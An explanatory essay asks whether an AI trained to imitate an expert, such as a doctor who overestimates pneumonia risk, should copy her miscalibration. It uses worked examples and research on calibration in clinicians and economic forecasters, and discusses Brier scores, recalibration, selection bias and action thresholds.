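# Should an AI Reproduce the Miscalibrations of the Expert It Imitates?

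## What it means for an AI to inherit an expert's miscalibration

Developers can make an AI system imitate the judgment of a particular expert, such as a doctor, an investor or a forecaster, by training or prompting a model with that person's writing and past decisions. The model can then answer new questions in the expert's place, which is useful because good experts are scarce and a model can work at any hour. But good experts also misjudge probabilities in systematic ways. Some are more confident than their record justifies, and others expect bad outcomes far more often than those outcomes occur. A model that imitates such an expert closely is likely to reproduce these errors along with the skill, so its developers have to decide whether they want it to.

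Nearly 200 doctors in China have built "AI doubles" of themselves on a platform being tested in nine hospitals, according to the newspaper article *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (姚, 2026). Qiao Yuchen, chief product officer of the company behind the platform, says the goal is to align each double with its doctor in values, diagnostic reasoning and preferences in judging risk. Qiao's team measures this alignment by rates of adoption, coverage, modification and editing. None of these compares the double's advice with what the patient turned out to have, so a double that exaggerated a risk exactly as its doctor does could do well on all of them.

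### The pneumonia doctor

A hypothetical doctor estimates the chance of pneumonia for each of 1,000 patients. She gives 200 of them a 90% chance, but only 120 (60%) have it. She gives the other 800 a 20% chance, but only 40 (5%) have it. The direction of her error is realistic, since *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports that 553 American practitioners also overestimated the chance of pneumonia.

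Suppose a hospital tunes a model on her judgments to make something like her expertise available on the night shift. For a new patient who resembles the 200, should the model put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, as she would, or at 60%? For a patient who resembles the 800, should it give 20% or 5%?

### Calibration, discrimination and two different errors

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the cases that a well-calibrated judge puts at 70%, about 70 in 100 turn out true. Miscalibration is any systematic gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The pneumonia doctor's gap is 30 percentage points in one group of patients and 15 in the other.

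Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that do not. One common measure is how often a random patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. A coin toss would score 0.5, and perfect sorting would score 1. The pneumonia doctor scores 0.83. If someone replaced every 90% in her notes with 60% and every 20% with 5%, she would still score 0.83, because the order of the patients would not change.

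Good discrimination can hide bad calibration, which can affect how many people are selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. On the measure of discrimination just described, the formulas were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary 20% cut-off for intervening, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

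Overestimating risk means giving a bad outcome a higher probability than its frequency warrants. The pneumonia doctor does this, since her probabilities add up to 340 expected cases (180 among the 200 patients and 160 among the 800) when only 160 patients are ill.

Overconfidence is a different error: being surer of one's answers than one's accuracy warrants. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measure it as average confidence in the favoured answer minus the share of answers that are right. For the 200 patients, the doctor's favoured answer is "pneumonia"; she is 90% sure and right 60% of the time. For the 800 it is "no pneumonia"; she is 80% sure and right 95% of the time. Across all 1,000 patients her confidence averages 82% and her accuracy is 88%. By this measure she is slightly underconfident overall, even though she expects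 more than twice as many cases as there are. (Psychologists also use "overestimation" for an inflated view of one's own performance. That is a form of overconfidence and has nothing to do with overestimating a risk.)

A finer tool separates probabilities that are too extreme from probabilities that are too high. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a model that works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The model draws a straight line from stated to actual log-odds:

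actual log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 means that the judge's probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%, and a β below 0 means that they are too high across the whole range. In the study, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. The line fitted to their early judgments had an α of about 0.28 and a β slightly above 0, so their probabilities were far too extreme and, if anything, a little too low. The pneumonia doctor's figures give an α of 0.93 and a β of −1.65, so her error is almost entirely that her probabilities are too high.

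The difference matters when correcting the judgments. Pulling every probability toward 50% would have helped the novices, but it would make the doctor's 20% worse, since 20% is already four times the true figure.

### Her Brier score

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not:

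Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. For the 200 patients at 90%, the doctor's squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the 120 who are ill and 0.9² = 0.81 for each of the 80 who are not, totaling 66. For the 800 patients at 20%, it is 0.64 for each of the 40 who are ill and 0.04 for each of the 760 who are not, totaling 56. The sum of 122, divided by 1,000 patients, gives a score of 0.122.

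If the doctor sorted her patients the same way but gave the true frequencies, 60% and 5%, she would score 0.086. Her actual score is 0.036 higher because of her miscalibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that a probability that is off by e raises the expected score by e². The doctor is off by 0.30 for a fifth of her patients and by 0.15 for the rest, and 0.2 × 0.30² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.036. Changing the probabilities she gives her two groups could not bring the score below 0.086. That would require sorting the patients better, by telling which of the 200 are really ill.

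A forecaster who gave all 1,000 patients the same 16% chance of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated, because 160 of them have it. But the forecaster's score would be 0.16 − 0.16², or about 0.134, which is worse than the doctor's.

| Forecast | For the 200 | For the 800 | Discrimination | Cost of miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own | 90% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.036 | 0.122 |
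| Her sorting, true frequencies | 60% | 5% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.086 |
| The same figure for everyone | 16% | 16% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.134 |

Her exaggerated probabilities carry information about individual patients that a flat 16% does not, which is why a hospital would want to imitate her.

Hoessly warns that a low Brier score does not prove good calibration, and that scores from different groups of patients are hard to compare. In his simulations, a model of osteoporosis that overstated every probability by ten percentage points typically scored 0.064, while a flawless model of smoking scored 0.168. Only 7% of patients in that data have osteoporosis, while 26% smoke, and low scores are easier to get when the outcome is rare. The three scores in the table are comparable because they concern the same 1,000 patients.

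### How a model comes to imitate a person

The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict what an expert did or said in each situation and then letting it act on the prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer collects expert demonstrations, chooses the form of the model, and adjusts its parameters to minimise a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's output and the expert's.

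For the pneumonia doctor, each demonstration would pair a patient's record with the probability she wrote down. If the model outputs 60% where she wrote 90%, the loss counts the difference as an error and training pushes the output up. The loss does not depend on whether the patient had pneumonia. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. That assumption is false for this doctor, and the training procedure would not reveal it.

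Training on preference ratings is a looser form of imitation. The model produces several answers, a person marks the better ones, and further training makes similar answers more likely. If the pneumonia doctor does the rating, she will probably favour answers that share her alarm. Ratings by ordinary users may also distort the model's confidence. Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, and found that the models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They suggest that training on human ratings might add to this overconfidence if people prefer answers that sound assured.

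Developers can combine the methods. In *Clinical large language model centered on electronic medical records*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues first trained a medical model on patient records and on material from practising physicians. They then rewarded it for matching attributes of the doctors' expertise, including their "diagnostic priors" and "risk thresholds". A diagnostic prior is a belief, held before any test, about how common a disease is, so it can include an overestimate of risk.

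Prompting takes less computing than further training because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer puts a description of the person before the question and asks the model to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, did this with each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text per person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the imitations and the people they imitated averaged only 0.20. An imitation that weak may reproduce little of an expert's skill or of her errors. A variant of this method retrieves relevant passages from an archive of the person's writings. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built such a system from ten years of one author's messages.

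Wellyanto and colleagues also distinguish tools customised for a person from agents that replicate the person. The pneumonia doctor's calibration is irrelevant to a customised program that learns how she likes her reports laid out. It becomes a concern once a system makes judgments in her place.

In the blood-cell study, an AI inherited its level of certainty from skilled annotators. It learned from the probabilities they gave to the images, which the researchers had pooled and adjusted. It classified about 94% of the cells correctly, but its probabilities expressed only a human level of certainty, well below what its accuracy justified. This made it underconfident, whereas a model that learned from the pneumonia doctor would overestimate the chance of pneumonia.

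### Expert, principal and affected person

The expert is the person the system imitates. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for, and the affected person is whoever bears the consequences. One person may fill all three roles, or a different party may fill each.

An investor might tune an agent on her own past trades and let it manage her savings. She is then the expert, the principal and the affected person. If she overestimates the chance of a crash, the agent will keep too much of her money in cash, and she will lose returns.

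In the hospital, each role belongs to a different party. The doctor is the expert, the hospital is the principal, and the patient is the affected person. A patient who takes antibiotics for pneumonia she does not have did not choose the doctor's errors and probably does not know about them.

In real arrangements, it can be harder to tell who fills each role. Malay Mail (2026) describes the AI double of Duan Tao, a Shanghai obstetrician, on a health app made by the technology company Ant Group. Duan chose the textbooks, case studies and social media posts that trained it, and within half a year it had 160,000 patients. Duan is the expert and the patients are the affected people. The principal could be Ant Group, which runs the app, or the patient who asks the question, and they may want different things from the double.

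### Copy, correct or report both

The hospital has three options for its model.

The hospital can build a faithful copy, meant to reproduce the expert's judgments, including the errors. The model then gives 90% and 20%, and the hospital tests it by checking whether the doctor would have given the same figures. Some builders of digital twins want this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a good twin as one that reproduces a person's knowledge, opinions and characteristic gaps, including the departures from rationality that behavioural economists have documented.

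The hospital can build a corrected system that sorts patients as the doctor does but gives the two groups probabilities of 60% and 5%, to match outcomes. This adjustment, called recalibration, passes the stated probabilities through a function fitted to observed frequencies. Here the function is a two-row table, because there are only two values to convert. The hospital tests the corrected probabilities against diagnoses, and the doctor may well disagree with them.

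Alternatively, the system can report both figures: the doctor would give this patient a 90% chance of pneumonia, and of the patients she puts at 90%, 60 in 100 have it. The reader of the report then decides how much weight to give each. If the system also acts without a reader, for instance by ordering treatment whenever the probability passes a set level, the hospital still has to choose which figure the system acts on.

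## How to measure an expert's miscalibration, and what has been found in clinicians and forecasters

To build a corrected system, the hospital needs the figures 60% and 5%, which it can get only by comparing the pneumonia doctor's probabilities with what happened to her patients. The builders of a faithful copy need the same comparison to know what they are copying. Published research gives some idea of how clinicians and forecasters tend to err, but individuals differ so much that an average from the literature cannot replace measuring the particular expert.

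### From estimates to a calibration table

The doctor writes down a numerical probability for each patient before anyone knows the outcome. If she reconstructs it from the chart months later, it may be influenced by what she has learned since. If she writes only "likely", nobody can check whether those patients were ill as often as she meant. The hospital then finds out who had pneumonia by a method that does not depend on her estimate. An analyst groups patients with similar probabilities and compares the share who were ill in each group with the probability she stated. For the pneumonia doctor, the result is the two-row table that the corrected system uses.

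Most experts use more than two different probabilities, so the analyst has to decide how wide to make the groups. Wide groups can hide an error that affects only part of the range, but narrow groups contain few cases. Fitting a straight line in log-odds avoids this choice by using every case to estimate two numbers, the slope α and the shift β. This method assumes that the expert's error follows a line.

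Questions with several possible answers need one more step. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) took the outcome that each forecaster considered most likely and treated its probability as the forecaster's confidence. They then grouped forecasts of similar confidence and counted how often the favoured outcome occurred. If a forecaster had two equal favourites and one of them occurred, the researchers counted half a hit.

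They also made forecasters give a probability to every possible outcome, adding up to 100%, because people who focus on a single outcome tend to inflate its probability. A doctor who has to think only about pneumonia may therefore give it a higher probability than one who must also consider bronchitis and asthma. The hospital should measure her calibration in the format that the system will use, or it may correct an error that she does not make in that format.

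An expert estimating a quantity, such as next year's inflation, can instead give a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that such ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Psychologists call this form of overconfidence "overprecision". It does not indicate whether the person's guesses are too high or too low.

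### How many cases are enough

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will not match the frequencies exactly, because of chance. If the true rate in a group is r and the group has n cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is:

standard error = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If the true rate is 60%, the standard error of the observed share is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 cases and 11 points with 20. The observed share falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so it will usually lie between 53% and 67% with 200 cases and between 38% and 82% with 20.

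The pneumonia doctor's error is so large that 20 patients she rated at 90% would probably be enough to detect it. Smaller errors require more cases. If another doctor says 70% where the true rate is 60%, the gap of 10 points is less than one standard error with 20 cases and almost three with 200. A gap of 5 points reaches two standard errors only with about 380 cases. A doctor who uses ten different probabilities would need that many cases for each one, or a few thousand patients in total.

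The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but forecasts often are not. Moore and colleagues had 494,552 forecasts, but these concerned only 344 questions. Everyone who made the same prediction about the next pope was right or wrong together. An event that surprises all economists, such as a pandemic, can also make hundreds of forecasts look overconfident at once. The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on the number of separate events than on the number of forecasts.

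### Clinicians overestimate disease

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 553 practitioners read four short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds low in the right lung. The researchers based the correct answers on published studies, and a panel of physicians settled the final ranges. The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the ranges from the evidence in brackets.

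| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

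Every median estimate is above its range. The researchers describe the overestimates as twofold to tenfold, but the overestimate for breast cancer before a mammogram is more than sixteenfold.

Most of the practitioners' error was in their estimates before the test. A test result should multiply the odds of disease by a fixed factor, called the likelihood ratio. Based on the evidence, this ratio is about 2.6 for a positive chest X-ray, but the practitioners' answers implied a median of 4.8. Even so, someone who starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and correctly multiplies by 2.6 still arrives at 91%, while someone who starts at 33%, in the middle of the evidence range, arrives at 56%. A better idea of how common pneumonia is in such patients would therefore have helped these practitioners much more than weighing the X-ray result correctly.

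Practitioners misread some other tests badly. After a negative mammogram, the typical practitioner did not lower the probability of cancer at all, though it should have fallen to a quarter of its previous value or less. The researchers also posed a purely arithmetical question: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, how likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be 1 true positive and about 50 false ones.

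The survey has limits as a measure of calibration. The practitioners judged written descriptions, without the reference aids they might use at work, and the researchers compared their estimates with published averages rather than with outcomes. Just over half of the practitioners were still in residency, the supervised training after medical school. More experience does not seem to correct the errors, though, since fully qualified physicians put the smoker's chance of pneumonia at 85% and residents put it at 80%. Estimates also varied widely. After a positive mammogram, the middle half of the fully qualified physicians' answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so the median is a poor guide to what any one of them believed.

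*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) found the same direction of error in a study of real patients. Physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that patients had pneumonia. But they were sensitive to how much more one symptom reveals than another, and they seemed to correctly use information about how common the disease was. The invented doctor is similar in that her probability estimates are wrong but her ranking of patients is useful.

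The error in real clinics may be larger than hers. Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons Can Bias Medical Decision*, cite a finding that doctors gave patients a 90% chance of pneumonia when only about 15% had it. The figure is second-hand and describes the patients who most alarmed the doctors.

One possible cause of overestimation is that doctors give too little weight to normal findings. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead report in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* that physicians misused normal findings in patients with acute cough. They suggest several reasons, including that people find it hard to process the absence of a problem and that patients dwell on what is wrong. A doctor who raises her estimate for every abnormal sign but does not lower it for normal ones will end up with an estimate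 that is too high. The practitioners who ignored a negative mammogram made this mistake.

### Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses

Researchers have measured doctors' overconfidence by asking them how sure they are of their diagnoses in cases with known answers. Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder, according to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013). The physicians were right in 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, according to Isabel Healthcare's *Patients' Diagnostic Accuracy is Better than Physicians!* (2013). But their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

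A rating of 6.4 out of 10 is not quite a probability of 64%, so subtracting 6 from 64 does not give an exact measure of the physicians' overconfidence. Comparing the two sets of cases is more informative. Accuracy fell by about 49 percentage points while confidence hardly changed, so a reader could not have used the ratings to tell which diagnoses to doubt. A model that learned to reproduce these ratings would express the same nearly constant confidence.

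Meyer's design can measure the calibration of physicians as a group but not of individual physicians. With four cases per person, the standard error of an individual's accuracy can be as large as 25 percentage points.

A calibration test also has to resemble the expert's work. Cucchetti and colleagues gave 278 specialists, most of them in digestive and liver disease, 50 general-knowledge statements, such as one about whether the Euphrates runs through Baghdad. The specialists' probabilities were too high below 60% and too low above it, so they claimed less certainty than their knowledge justified. The researchers conclude that a bias in self-confidence could lead such specialists into medical errors, but this inference is weak because calibration on general knowledge may have little to do with calibration on diagnoses. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guessing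 weights, and found that those who overestimated their performance on one task did not reliably do so on the others. Overprecision might be more stable across tasks, depending on how the researcher measures it.

### Economic forecasters

In its quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen economists to divide 100% of probability among ranges of, for example, next year's growth. The survey goes back to 1968 and gives researchers an unusually long record of numerical probabilities with known outcomes. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, and The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) summarises their results. On average, the economists were 53% confident and were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

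That is a gap of 30 percentage points. The economists gave too much probability to their favoured range, whether it was high or low. Campbell and Moore found little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). The economists' error is nearly the opposite of the pneumonia doctor's, whose probabilities are too high but hardly too extreme. Campbell and Moore also explored one half of the data for patterns and gave priority to results that held in the other half, a precaution that a hospital could copy.

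An average over all forecasts can still hide errors in opposite directions. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Marco Del Negro examines the same survey from 1982 to 2022. He divides each forecaster's squared error by the variance of the probability distribution the forecaster gave, which is the squared error the forecaster should have expected. A ratio of 1 means the errors were as large as expected, and a higher ratio means overconfidence.

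For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4. Because the ratio uses squared errors, the typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters' own probabilities implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the estimates were below 1, so the economists were if anything too cautious. The evidence is firmest for growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error included 1 at every horizon. The general pattern held when Del Negro and his co-authors left out the COVID period, although the degree of long-range overconfidence changed.

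If a bank tunes a model on one of these economists and corrects it by spreading all its probabilities more widely, the correction may improve the forecasts for the year after next but worsen those for next quarter. The bank would need to measure the error separately for each horizon. A hospital may likewise need separate figures for common and rare diseases, or for the emergency department and the clinic.

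The economists seem to trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separated public news from whatever else led each forecaster to revise a forecast. Forecasters overreacted to this remainder, stayed too close to their earlier forecasts, and often gave too little weight to public news. A model in which forecasters underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of 2 to 5 reproduced this pattern. Errors also fell when the researchers replaced each forecaster's private information with the average of everyone's, which supports this account.

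Published forecasts may also differ from what forecasters believe, since an economist can gain attention by standing out. Broer and Kohlhas considered this possibility for inflation forecasts in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*. Such incentives can explain why individuals revise their forecasts too much. But Broer and Kohlhas also found that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information, which the leading models of strategic behaviour do not predict. A model in which forecasters sincerely overrate their own information fitted both findings.

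### What a forecasting tournament achieved

The best results come from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Moore and colleagues report on three years in which 2,860 volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. IARPA chose questions it considered hard. The volunteers were well educated, and many spent several hours a week forecasting, but the project did not select them for expertise on the topics.

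On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. Moore and colleagues give 3% in their abstract. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour's training. The training encouraged them to consider how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, and watch for both overconfidence and excess caution.

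| Condition | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Some rows do not subtract exactly because of rounding. The 1% in the abstract is the figure for trained teams. The evidence that training reduces overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that teamwork does. Among people who worked alone, training produced a statistically significant reduction in overconfidence that lasted the whole forecasting year. Teamwork clearly improved accuracy, but the differences in overconfidence between teams and individuals with the same training were small enough to be due to chance.

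Even here, the most extreme forecasts were unreliable. About 8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, and these came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts at 95% came true more often, 90% of the time. Bold forecasts that people made soon after a question opened were the least reliable. An AI that imitates even a well-calibrated forecaster could therefore need to correct its highest probabilities.

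Overconfidence also varied from person to person. Among untrained people who worked alone, its standard deviation was 9.4 points, so a person one standard deviation above the mean was about 14 points overconfident. Some of that spread is luck, because the average forecaster answered 65 questions, which gives a standard error of about 6 points for one person's accuracy. Real differences between people probably remain, but people's ratings of their own expertise on a question would not have identified them, since those ratings were not strongly related to accuracy or calibration.

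### Feedback

Moore and colleagues contrast their volunteers with the political experts Philip Tetlock studied for his 2005 book. Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 on long-term outcomes in their own fields, and by about 3 on short-term outcomes outside their fields. In 1977, by contrast, Murphy and Winkler documented good calibration among American weather forecasters.

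One difference is feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Tetlock's experts rarely received prompt and unambiguous feedback. They also lacked training in probability and were not rewarded for accuracy, and a pundit can benefit from bold claims. The tournament gave its forecasters what those experts had lacked, including regularly updated Brier scores and a public ranking.

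Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that feedback mattered, but their data cannot establish it, because all the volunteers received feedback and there was no group without it to compare them with. If practice and feedback had produced the good calibration, it should also have improved over the three years, but it did not, because it was good from the start. The volunteers' Brier score was 0.14 in the last week of each question, and the weather forecasters' was 0.13 for the next day's rain, but this comparison cannot establish the effect of feedback either, because the two groups forecast different events.

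Other evidence suggests that seeing outcomes is not enough to correct overconfidence. The economists in the Philadelphia survey receive the latest official figures with every questionnaire, so they can see how their earlier forecasts did, yet they remain overconfident. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes experiments in which Albert Mannes and Don Moore tested feedback. The feedback counteracted overprecision only when they exaggerated people's errors to 2.5 times their real size. The tournament's success may have depended on combining scores, training and a reason to care about accuracy.

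The pneumonia doctor gets less feedback on her judgments than any of these forecasters. If she sends a patient home with antibiotics and the patient recovers, she may never learn whether it was pneumonia. She would not discover from her daily work that when she puts the chance of pneumonia at 90%, patients have it only 60% of the time.

### Random slips can look like overconfidence

A person's stated probabilities vary for no good reason. A doctor may write 80% for a chart on Monday and 60% for the same one on Friday. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that such noise alone can make a person look miscalibrated.

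Suppose an expert answers 400 hard questions and 400 easy ones. Her private confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 60% for each hard question and 80% for each easy one. But a quarter of the time, at random, she writes down 80% for a hard question or 60% for an easy one.

| | Writes 60% | Writes 80% | Average stated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hard questions | 300 (180 right) | 100 (60 right) | 65% | 60% |
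| 400 easy questions | 100 (80 right) | 300 (240 right) | 75% | 80% |
| Share right | 65% | 75% | | |

If an analyst groups the answers by the probability the expert wrote, the expert turns out to be right only 75% of the time when she wrote 80%, and 65% of the time when she wrote 60%, so her probabilities look too extreme. If the analyst groups them by difficulty instead, she looks overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have often observed it in real data. In this example it comes entirely from slips of the pen, which can only raise her answers on hard questions and lower them on easy ones. Real scales also have ends, so noise tends to push answers near the top down and answers near the bottom up.

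Noise cannot explain all miscalibration. In the example, her confidence and accuracy both average 70% over all 800 questions, because the slips cancel out. But the pneumonia doctor expects 340 cases of pneumonia when there are 160, and slips that go up as often as down cannot produce such a surplus. Noise also cannot explain the main result of the survey of practitioners. If their answers were merely noisy, about half should have been too low, but for the smoker with a cough, at least three-quarters of them gave 75% or more, when the evidence supports 42% at most.

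Results about extremeness are more vulnerable to noise, which pulls the slope α below 1 even when the underlying beliefs are sound. Part of the apparent overconfidence of the novices who judged blood cells may therefore be noise. In 1997 Budescu, Wallsten and Wing Tung Au used a model of random error to separate it from systematic trends, and Moore and colleagues cite their work for the view that noise alone does not explain overconfidence. The economists' result also looks hard to dismiss as noise, because only a great deal of noise could turn good calibration into a gap of 30 points across all forecasts.

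A hospital can measure the noise in a doctor's judgments by mixing some charts she has already judged into her pile. If the expert in the example judged every question twice and her slips were independent, her two answers would differ in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of cases. An analyst could use that figure to calculate the slip rate and estimate what her calibration would be without the slips.

This is worth doing for anyone who wants to know what she really believes. Someone who only wants to correct her written figures can ignore the cause, since an answer of 80% should become 75% either way.

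### Patients whom nobody tested

The table for the pneumonia doctor assumes that the hospital knows the outcome for all 1,000 patients, but in practice doctors choose whom to test. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia. In Meyer's study, more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests, so the diagnoses that most needed checking could be the least likely to be checked.

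Suppose the pneumonia doctor orders X-rays for all 200 of her 90% patients, but for only 200 of the 800 to whom she gives 20%. She picks the 200 who look worst, and they include 30 of the 40 in that group who have pneumonia. Assume for now that X-rays are always accurate. An analyst who uses only the tested patients will find that 30 of 200, or 15%, had pneumonia, so her 20% will appear to be 5 points too high. It is actually 15 points too high, because only 5% of the 800 had pneumonia. A system corrected with these records would give the untested patients a risk of 15%, three times the rate for the whole group.

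More records of the same kind would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias, so the analyst would become more certain of the wrong figure.

Counting untested patients as healthy can also give the wrong rate. Here it gives 30 of 800, or just under 4%, which is close to the truth because the doctor missed few cases. If she had chosen patients for X-rays at random, they would have included about 10 of the 40 who were ill, and the same rule would have given about 1%. Without any assumption about the 600 untested patients, we know from the records only that between 30 and 630 of the 800 were ill, or 4% to 79%. We therefore cannot tell whether 20% is too high or too low.

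The hospital can solve the problem by testing some patients regardless of the doctor's opinion. If it tests 150 of the 600 untested patients, chosen at random, it should find two or three with pneumonia. Each patient in the sample represents four of the 600, so the estimate for all 800 would be about 30 + 10 = 40 cases, or 5%, with a standard error of less than one percentage point. This costs money and exposes some people to an X-ray that their doctor did not consider necessary. Following up the same patients by telephone would be cheaper but less certain.

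X-rays can also be wrong. The survey of practitioners cites evidence that a patient like the smoker with a cough has a 46–65% chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray and a 10–19% chance after a negative one. If a hospital scores the doctor's estimates against X-rays, it measures how well she predicts X-ray results rather than pneumonia. It would be more accurate to have other physicians review the whole course of the illness without seeing her estimate.

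Written cases and published averages avoid these difficulties, but they do not show how a doctor judges her own patients. Tournament questions also avoid these difficulties, because IARPA accepted only questions with unambiguous answers. But 72 of its 344 questions were conditional, for example on whether the UN would first extend its sanctions list against North Korea, and the researchers could score only the forecasts for the condition that came about. A doctor's prognosis is often conditional too. If she expects a patient to deteriorate without antibiotics and prescribes them, the patient's recovery does not test her prediction.

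## Telling a mistaken belief from a preference about risk

Suppose the hospital has no written probabilities from the pneumonia doctor, only her treatment records. She gave antibiotics to all 1,000 patients, although only 160 had pneumonia. She may have overestimated how likely the other 840 were to have it. Or she may have judged the risks correctly but preferred treating many healthy people to missing one sick one. Her treatment records would be the same in both cases. The hospital may want to correct an overestimate, because it is an error. But a strong dislike of missing cases is a risk attitude, meaning how much weight she gives to bad outcomes apart from how likely she thinks they are, and changing it would replace her values with someone else's.

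### The action threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has pneumonia, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it, such as side effects and antibiotic resistance. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected gain from treating is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p / (1 − p) is greater than H / B, which is the same as:

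p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the expected benefit of treating exceeds the expected harm. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit is 9 times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and if the benefit is 24 times the harm, it is 1/25, or 4%.

Two kinds of doctor would therefore treat everyone. A mistaken doctor believes that the 800 lower-risk patients each have a 20% chance of pneumonia, and her threshold for treatment is 10%. A cautious doctor knows that their chance is 5%, but her threshold is 4%.

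Whether the hospital's system should treat only the 200 higher-risk patients depends on how the benefit of treating an ill patient compares with the harm of an unnecessary treatment. Suppose that harm is 1 unit and the benefit is 9. Treating everyone, of whom 160 are ill and 840 are not, gains 160 × 9 − 840 = 600 units. Treating only the 200, of whom 120 are ill and 80 are not, gains 120 × 9 − 80 = 1,000. If the benefit is 24 units instead, treating everyone gains 3,000 and treating only the 200 gains 2,800.

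| Benefit to harm | Threshold | Treat all 1,000 | Treat only the 200 | Effect of treating fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 600 | 1,000 | +400 |
| 24 to 1 | 4% | 3,000 | 2,800 | −200 |

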